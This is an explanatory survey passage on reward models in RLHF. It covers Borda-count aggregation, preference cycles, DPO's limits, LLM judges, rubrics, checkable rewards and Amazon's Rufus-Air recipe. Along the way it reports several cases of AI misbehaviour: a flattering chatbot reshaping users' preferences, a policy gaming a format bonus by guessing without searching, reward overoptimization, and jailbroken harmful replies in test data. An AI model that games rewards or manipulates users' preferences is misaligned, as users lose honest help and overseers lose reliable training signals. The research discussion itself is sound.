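Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks three or more responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders responses by their average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any score to any response.

Under Borda count, a response that most people like best can lose. If 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A, then B wins.

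| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, about 0.3 above A, although most people prefer A to B. Without C, A would get the higher reward. The developer can therefore change the order of two responses by including or leaving out a third, even when nobody's opinion of those two has changed.

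Borda count partly reflects strength of preference, because a response gets more points from a person who ranks more responses below it. Here the 40% rank A last, which lowers its score. But the number of responses ranked between two others is a crude measure of how much someone prefers one to the other.

The rule also gives labelers a reason to lie. If the 60% in the example falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Paid labelers may not care enough to do this, but users who rate a product they rely on might.

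Pooling still ranks responses by average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, with some mild conditions on its shape. That could be roughly true of differences in taste between two similar summaries. It isn't true of the Pell Grant answer, because people differ much more about it than about an ordinary answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that returns a range of possible scores for each response, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested it on Anthropic's HH data, in which some labels are based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, without marking which were which. The test pairs set a safe reply against a harmful one obtained with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1%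 of pairs. Scoring each response near the bottom of its range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

Using the bottom of the range means siding with whoever likes a response least. This makes sense when the objection is that the response is dangerous. On other questions, it could let a few people with extreme views block responses that would help almost everyone.

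### Preferences that go in circles

A group can have preferences that no set of scores reproduces, even if each member is perfectly consistent. Take three equal groups with these rankings:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose two thirds of people prefer response A to response B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. Each prediction is off by 17 percentage points, and more data won't reduce the error. No ranking of the three can match more than 56% of individual choices, whereas a model that takes both responses as input could match 67%.

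The reward also depends on which pairs people compared. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly by putting A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when two thirds actually prefer C. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows that a fitted reward generally depends on the policy that generated the responses, even with unlimited data. Refreshing the data with a new policy's responses can therefore change the reward even if nobody's preferences have changed.

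Small shifts in the population can have large effects too. If group 1 grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each, A gets a slightly higher reward than B and C. A policy trained to maximize the reward without a KL penalty would then always answer A, although 66% of people prefer C to A. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the policy should give all three answers about equally often.

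Constructing such cycles is easier than estimating how common they are. A developer could estimate this by having many people compare all three pairs among the same three responses, but ordinary preference datasets rarely include such comparisons.

### Whose preferences a reward model learns

An obvious response to these problems is to learn each person's preferences instead of pooling them. *Personalized RewardBench* tests how well current reward models judge responses against one user's criteria. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two responses to each of 2,830 questions, one that met the user's criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for fit with the criteria and the second kind about 1.5.

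The highest accuracy was 75.9%, which Gemini 3 Flash reached on questions about lifestyle and personal development. The benchmark normally gives reward models the question and the responses but no information about the user. A model that doesn't know who is asking can't adapt to that person, so any accuracy above 50% must come from preferences that users share or from differences in the general quality of the responses. Raters gave the preferred responses about 4.9 for helpfulness and the others about 4.4, so the differences in quality were not negligible. The 75.9% is therefore weak evidence of how well a reward model could learn one person's preferences.

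In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of five raters. Two PhD students each rated 2,000 research ideas written in response to 400 real requests, and three LLMs rated the same ideas. All five models started from the same 27-billion-parameter network. The table shows how often each kind of model correctly ordered two ideas that a student had rated differently, on 80 requests left out of training.

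| Student | Own reward model | Other student's reward model | Reward models trained on LLM ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD student 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4–67.1% |
| PhD student 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8–62.0% |

Each student's own model did best, but the other student's model was only 2 to 5 points behind. Most of what the models learned was common to both students, and with 80 requests the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The models trained on LLM ratings did much worse. Part of this difference may come from the setup, because the LLMs gave each idea seven scores and their reward models also received a literature review. Even so, LLM ratings look like a poor substitute for either student's.

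Gu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against each reward model. One student preferred their own policy's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. Both results are compatible with no preference. Neither student compared their own policy's ideas with those from the other student's policy, so the experiment doesn't show that the personal part of the reward produced ideas better suited to that person.

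Personal reward models avoid the Pell Grant problem if low-income students get their own. But they need far more labels per person than most users would give, and they don't remove the other ambiguities. One person's choices can still reflect a false belief. A developer must also decide what to do when an answer that suits one user harms somebody else.

### Preferences that change

Lambert notes that a person's preferences drift during and after labeling, while developers may go on training with the same labels for years. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would reveal the drift. Deciding which set of answers to use is harder, because people change their minds for different reasons.

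Some preferences change because people learn something. A person may stop preferring an answer after finding out that it was wrong, and the later choice is then the better guide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss proposals for systems that aim at what people would want if they were better informed, but argue that this doesn't cover every case. Someone may take up an art form to come to appreciate it, or may lower their expectations to fit a life with few options. In both cases, neither the earlier nor the later preference is simply the better-informed one.

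The problem becomes more serious when the AI system causes the change. Suppose half of a chatbot's users prefer frank answers and half prefer flattering ones, and its reward model always favors flattery. The reward model matches 50% of their choices. If a year of flattering answers leaves 80% of users preferring flattery, the same reward model matches 80% of their choices, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would record a large improvement.

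*Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects to using expressed preferences as the measure of success because people form their preferences partly through using the system. High satisfaction could mean that the system respects what they want or that it has changed what they want. An experiment could separate some of these effects by giving similar groups frank or flattering chatbots for several months and comparing how their preferences shift. It would show how much the chatbot influenced them, but pairwise comparisons can't settle the moral question of whether that influence was acceptable.

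Training on single responses does little to directly reward a policy for changing its users, because the reward is assigned before any such change can happen. The risk that a policy will learn to change its users is greater when developers reward long-term approval, or repeatedly retrain on choices by people who have been using earlier versions.

### Is preference the right thing to measure?

These problems bear on construct validity, the question of whether the reward measures what it should. Lambert argues that no single number can model human preferences perfectly. The usual justification for trying is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, which shows that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy four conditions. The person must be able to compare any two options, the preferences must not go in circles, and the other two conditions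 govern choices between gambles. In Lambert's view, essentially none of these hold in RLHF. For example, preferences depend on the wording of the question, and a reward model must combine honesty, tone, length and taste into one score.

If the conditions fail, no exact reward exists, but the resulting error can still be small. A cycle like the one above makes predictions wrong by 17 points, but if cycles affect only 3% of pairs, the average error from them is about half a point. Lambert's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt the score under heavy optimization than to expect it to be useless. Lambert also calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because developers want a good policy and use a preference score to get one.

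Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. They say people work out their preferences from their values and reasons, and sometimes the reasons don't settle the matter. Their example is someone choosing between a democracy with a severe risk of poverty and a secure life without political freedom. Perhaps neither option is better, yet they aren't equally good either. A reward model has to score one higher or score both the same.

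Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that RLHF labels often don't record what labelers want for themselves. A labeler following written instructions judges whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, so the label is evidence about those standards. In one of their examples, most users would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether a chatbot should generate them. They want developers to aim openly at the standards of a good assistant and to let the people affected help set them. They accept that a single reward can work for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value off against another.

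Asking labelers to apply a standard rather than state a preference makes some disputes easier to settle, because a labeler can point to the rule a response breaks. But people must still judge whether a response meets the standard. Their judgments will sometimes conflict or rest on false beliefs, and someone has to combine them, so standards would have many of the same problems as comparisons.

If reasons matter, developers could collect them along with the choices. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied LLM judges that write a critique before choosing between two responses. In 20–30% of correct choices, the critique was flawed, for instance because it focused on a minor point and missed the main fault. With only two options, a judge can easily be right for the wrong reason. The paper assessed the judges' critiques by comparing them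 with human ones, so a critique that identified a real fault the person hadn't mentioned could count as flawed. Judges trained to match human critiques as well as human choices chose correctly more often than judges trained on choices alone.

The practical reply to both positions is that a reward model is a tool for training policies and doesn't have to describe anyone's preferences exactly. Sun and colleagues argue that it only needs to put responses in the right order, since any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best response. InstructGPT supports this view, since labelers preferred its answers to GPT-3's by a wide margin even though its reward model matched individual labels only about 70% of the time. Skalse and colleagues also support it by showing that many rewards that differ from the true one still lead to the best policy.

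Knowing the right order of responses is enough for best-of-n sampling, but not for training with a KL penalty or for a policy deciding whether to guess. When people disagree, the right order is itself unclear. In the example where 60% of people gain 1 from choosing A over B and 40% lose 5, most people prefer A, but average welfare is higher under B.

The practical reply also requires a way to tell whether a policy is good. If the test is another round of comparisons, a policy that gives answer A wins 60% of them and looks successful. To discover the harm, the developer would have to measure something else, such as how many low-income students applied for a grant.

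## Methods that do without a separately trained reward model

Developers can avoid training a separate reward model, and much of the work that involves, by training the policy directly on the preference pairs, asking an existing language model to judge responses, or having a program check the results. Training still needs a way to judge which responses are better, and that also has to be validated.

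### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the fitting of the reward and the training of the policy into one step. Their derivation starts from the best policy under the KL-penalized objective, which multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

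Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can calculate. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. The loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

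This is the ordinary reward-model loss with the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, in place of the score. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and 90% of people prefer one response to another. The correct reward gap is then 2.2, so the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's has to become about 3.6 billion times what it was under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If both responses have 200 tokens, it is enough to shift each token's probability by about 5.5%, up for the preferred response and down for the other.

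DPO needs no reward model or value function, and the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on summarization and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it did at least as well as existing methods, including PPO.

DPO trains on the same preference pairs, however, so the policy learns their noise and shared biases directly. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DPO "does not make reward modeling disappear completely". When a pair has only one label, the fit still keeps improving as the gap between the two responses' scores widens. Training therefore pushes a reward model's scores apart, and in DPO it pushes the probability of the rejected response toward zero, however large $\beta$ is.

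Rafailov and colleagues also prove that an implicit reward can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, apart from a constant for each prompt. The proof assumes that the policy can give any probability to any response, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, which can raise A's probability only by lowering B's. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises A's probability to fit them, which makes B, the best response, less likely. With equal starting probabilities and $\beta=1$, the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.85, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A separate reward model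 could score all three responses correctly, and a policy trained against it would favor B.

The effect is probably milder in a language model with billions of parameters. Still, Gopalan and colleagues' corrected method, which adds variables to the loss, consistently beat DPO at matching held-out preferences. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also proves that DPO optimizes a different objective from RLHF when an implicit assumption in the derivation fails.

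### Why implicit rewards generalize differently

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same six language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. These are the average accuracies after training on UltraFeedback:

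| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models were less accurate on familiar kinds of prompt but more accurate on unfamiliar subjects, so the claim that implicit rewards generalize worse is only partly true. Razin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a reliance on particular words. An implicit reward is computed from token probabilities, which must sum to one at each position. Making "yes" more probable as the first word of a reply therefore takes probability away from "certainly", which means the same thing. An explicit reward model can give both replies a high score because its internal representations of them are similar.

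A small experiment shows how strong this effect can be. Researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement, using four agreeing and four disagreeing replies. Both kinds of model ranked all the original replies correctly. When the replies were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, which means they almost always preferred the disagreeing reply.

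Another proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once. The implicit models recognized correct routes 99.3% of the time but never produced one, so recognizing good answers doesn't require being able to write them.

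### Overoptimization in direct methods

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found the same rise and fall in quality as in RLHF. With weak KL penalties, policies often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. A 1-billion-parameter model declined almost immediately, while a 6.9-billion-parameter one held up better. IPO, a variant whose loss is lowest at a fixed gap between preferred and rejected responses instead of an infinite one, was the least affected.

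According to the paper, this happens because the pairs constrain the policy too little. The loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses in each pair. Both can become less probable during training, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has compared.

DPO also makes it harder to check whether the learned reward matches people's judgments of the trained policy. The implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no relation to how often the policy's answers won. Its average over the policy's own responses always equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, so it rises as the policy drifts from that model, whether or not the responses improve. Finding out what people think of those responses requires new judgments, and DPO adds no evidence that the original labels reflected what people want.

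### LLM judges and AI-labelled data

Developers give an LLM judge written instructions for comparing pairs of responses. Careful developers have it compare each pair twice with the order swapped, because a judge may favor whichever response comes first. The verdicts can serve as rewards during training or as labels for a reward model or DPO. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to a 2022 project by Bai and colleagues that used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. An AI label costs under a cent. Using a judge's scores directly also avoids training a reward model on an early policy's responses and then applying it to a later policy's.

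Five recent sources report how often judges agree with people, on very different tasks. In *DSArena* (2026), users compared data-analysis reports written by AI agents. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), experts compared research plans, and in *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared chatbot answers containing advertising. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people decided whether a response broke a particular written rule. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose between answers to their own questions.

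| Source | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *DSArena*, 500 user votes | GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% |
| *DSArena*, 500 user votes | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% |
| *DSArena*, 500 user votes | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% |
| *Training AI Co-Scientists*, majority of three experts | GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% |
| *Training AI Co-Scientists*, majority of three experts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% |
| *Training AI Co-Scientists*, majority of three experts | Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% |
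| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, clear preferences | GPT-5.2 | 55.5–61.1% |
| *LLMAdBench*, ties allowed | Majority of eight judges | 48–50% |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, yes-or-no rule violations | One judge | 86.7% |

On open-ended comparisons, even recent language-model judges agree with people only about as often as ordinary reward models do. Human inconsistency explains only part of the disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 predicted about 58% of clear preferences, while participants who judged such pairs again three days later repeated their choice 73.9% of the time.

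Researchers often measure how closely a judge matches the median of several people's ratings, which can make the judge look better than it is. The median is less noisy than one person's rating, so the judge has an easier target than people who are compared with one another. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) gave people the same advantage by comparing each person with the median of the others. On three software tasks, such as rating summaries of code, the best judges from the original studies then did worse than people overall. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges did not consistently improve the results.

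Model judges had also seemed to beat people on the items that people disputed most. He et al. reproduced this apparent advantage on code summaries by putting a person in the judge's place. The advantage appears because researchers select items on which the other raters disagree, which lowers those raters' agreement but not that of the person or model being compared with them.

### How errors move into the judge

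A developer who replaces a reward model with a judge inherits the judge's biases. In *DSArena*, people chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, while the three judges did so 56.7% of the time on average. The judges chose the report with more tool calls behind it more often than people did (67.9% against 60.6%), and they also favored reports with more generated files more than people did. Training a policy on these verdicts would reward extra tool calls more than users value them. The judges may have been right to give figures less weight, but then their verdicts are evidence of good analysis rather than of what users prefer.

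Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *MindTailor*, pairs of judges agreed 82–91% of the time, excluding ties. In *LLMAdBench*, a panel of eight judges did worse than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences.

A judge trained on human labels, called a generative reward model, writes a critique before giving its verdict. The usual training method rewards the judge whenever its verdict matches the label, so it also reinforces flawed critiques that end in correct verdicts. Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

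This is difficult to fix without people. On 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished sound critiques from flawed ones 73% of the time unaided and 92% of the time with a human critique for comparison. GPT-5 mini did so 49% and 86% of the time. Because human critiques are expensive, Wang and colleagues trained another network to predict how well a critique would score. That network is itself a reward model, which makes its own errors and has to be updated as the judge changes.

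### Written rubrics

A rubric replaces the question "which response is better?" with a list of narrower ones, such as whether a research plan includes a control group. A judge checks each item, and the developer combines the results into a score. Both people and judges agree more readily on narrow questions. In *EUDAIMONIA*, two people agreed 88.9% of the time on whether a response broke a rule, only slightly more often than the judge agreed with a person. The comparison is fair because both figures measure agreement with an individual person, but it covers only 90 items.

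Judges can still apply a rubric differently from its authors. In *Training AI Co-Scientists*, when experts said a plan failed an item, the judges agreed 89–98% of the time. But the judges were stricter than the experts overall, probably because they treated partly met criteria as failures.

High agreement on each item doesn't show that the total score predicts which response people prefer. A condolence message could acknowledge the loss, offer help and stay under 100 words, and still read like a form letter. Training on the rubric doesn't reward the policy for improving anything the rubric omits. Checking the judge's accuracy can't show whether the rubric reflects what people want, which depends on who wrote it.

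### Rewards that a program can check

A program can score a response by comparing its final answer with the known solution, without predicting anybody's preferences. It needs no preference comparisons, so it has no label noise to fit. Its result doesn't depend on the random seed, and it applies the same test to responses unlike any earlier ones. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that people still supply the answers or tests but don't have to inspect each response.

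There is therefore no need to ask whether the reward predicts human labels, but passing the check may not be what people want. Code can pass every test and be unreadable, and a correct solution can be useless to a student who needed an explanation. Policies can also exploit simple rules. When Chang and colleagues trained the search stage of Rufus-Air, they gave a bonus for putting a final answer in the required format. They removed the bonus after the policy learned to get it by guessing without searching.

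Yang and colleagues list creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks among the tasks that can't be checked exactly because several different results can be good. Some researchers reward a model for being confident, or for giving the same answer in many attempts. These methods need no human judgments, but if 10 of 16 attempts reach the same wrong answer, training reinforces that answer.

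### The methods compared

In this table, "unmet" means that the method supplies no evidence of its own. A developer can still collect some by asking people.

| Method | Cost or instability removed | Predicts new human labels | Predicts judgments of optimized outputs | Expresses what people want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Separate reward model, value function, sampling during training | Testable on held-out pairs | Unmet; the implicit reward rises with drift | Unmet |
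| LLM judge | Human labels, reward-model training | Often only about two thirds | Unmet | Unmet; depends on the instructions |
| Generative reward model | Scores without reasons | Testable, but correct verdicts can have bad reasons | Unmet | Unmet |
| AI-labelled pairs | Human labels | Unmet; held-out pairs test agreement with the AI | Unmet | Unmet |
| Written rubric | Vague overall judgments | High for single items, uncertain for the total | Unmet | Unmet; depends on who wrote the list |
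| Program check | Preference labels and their noise | Not applicable | Not applicable | Unmet beyond what the program checks |
| Off-the-shelf reward model | New labels, reward-model training | Tested on its maker's data | Unmet for a new policy | Unmet |

Developers often combine these methods. Lambert describes current post-training as many rounds of scoring new responses with a reward model or LLM judge and then applying DPO, PPO or simple selection, alongside training on checkable rewards.

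### Rufus-Air's final stage

Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe uses program checks for mathematics and code and a rubric judge for instruction following. The rubric stage raised the score on IFBench, a test of following exact instructions, from 63.8% to 77.8%. Chang and colleagues saw no serious gaming of the judge, which they attribute to the task being close to what the policy could already do.

They still used a learned reward model in the last stage, because answers had grown longer over the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, and because none of those stages checked final answers for harmful or incoherent content. They chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own responses.

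The reward model was Skywork's public 8-billion-parameter model, built on Qwen3. The 75,815 prompts came from HH, but the training did not use HH's labels. The only human preference data came from the labels Skywork had used for its model.

Training on all of HH's prompts worsened coding and instruction following, so Chang and colleagues removed prompts with empty or broken responses. Prompts from HelpSteer3 were more varied, but the reward model scored the answers unreliably, and scientific reasoning got worse. The reward model also couldn't judge whether a response met complicated constraints, so the team couldn't use prompts for agents. They also added a length penalty.

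The final stage raised the win rate on the hard-prompt part of Arena-Hard from 83.1% to 89.1%. The gain on creative writing was larger, and other tracked benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points. These results are encouraging because the policy came from a different model family, GLM, and Malik and colleagues had found that even a smaller mismatch could hurt training. But the official version of GLM-4.5-Air, built on the same base model, scored 60.3% on creative writing, compared with 53.0% for Rufus-Air.

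An LLM judge decided all these wins. The reward model also appears to be the one that matched only 59.6% of people's choices on everyday requests in the *DualEval* comparison. Human raters would have to compare responses from before and after the last stage to show whether people prefer the final answers.
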